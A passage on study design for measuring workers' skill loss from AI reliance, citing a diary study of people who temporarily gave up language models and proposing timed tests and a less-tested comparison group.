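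People can also postpone work until they get AI back. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who gave up language models for a time, found that some did this or abandoned tasks. An employer who judged them on the work they completed might see only the easier tasks. A set test with a time limit would prevent postponement. The workers also often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, so they had not fully realised how much it sped them up.

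Finally, the tests may protect the skill they measure, because each one gives workers practice without help. Some workers should therefore take only the first and last tests. If they lose more skill than colleagues tested every three months, then regular testing is an inexpensive way to preserve skill, and the regularly tested group's results understate the loss among ordinary users.
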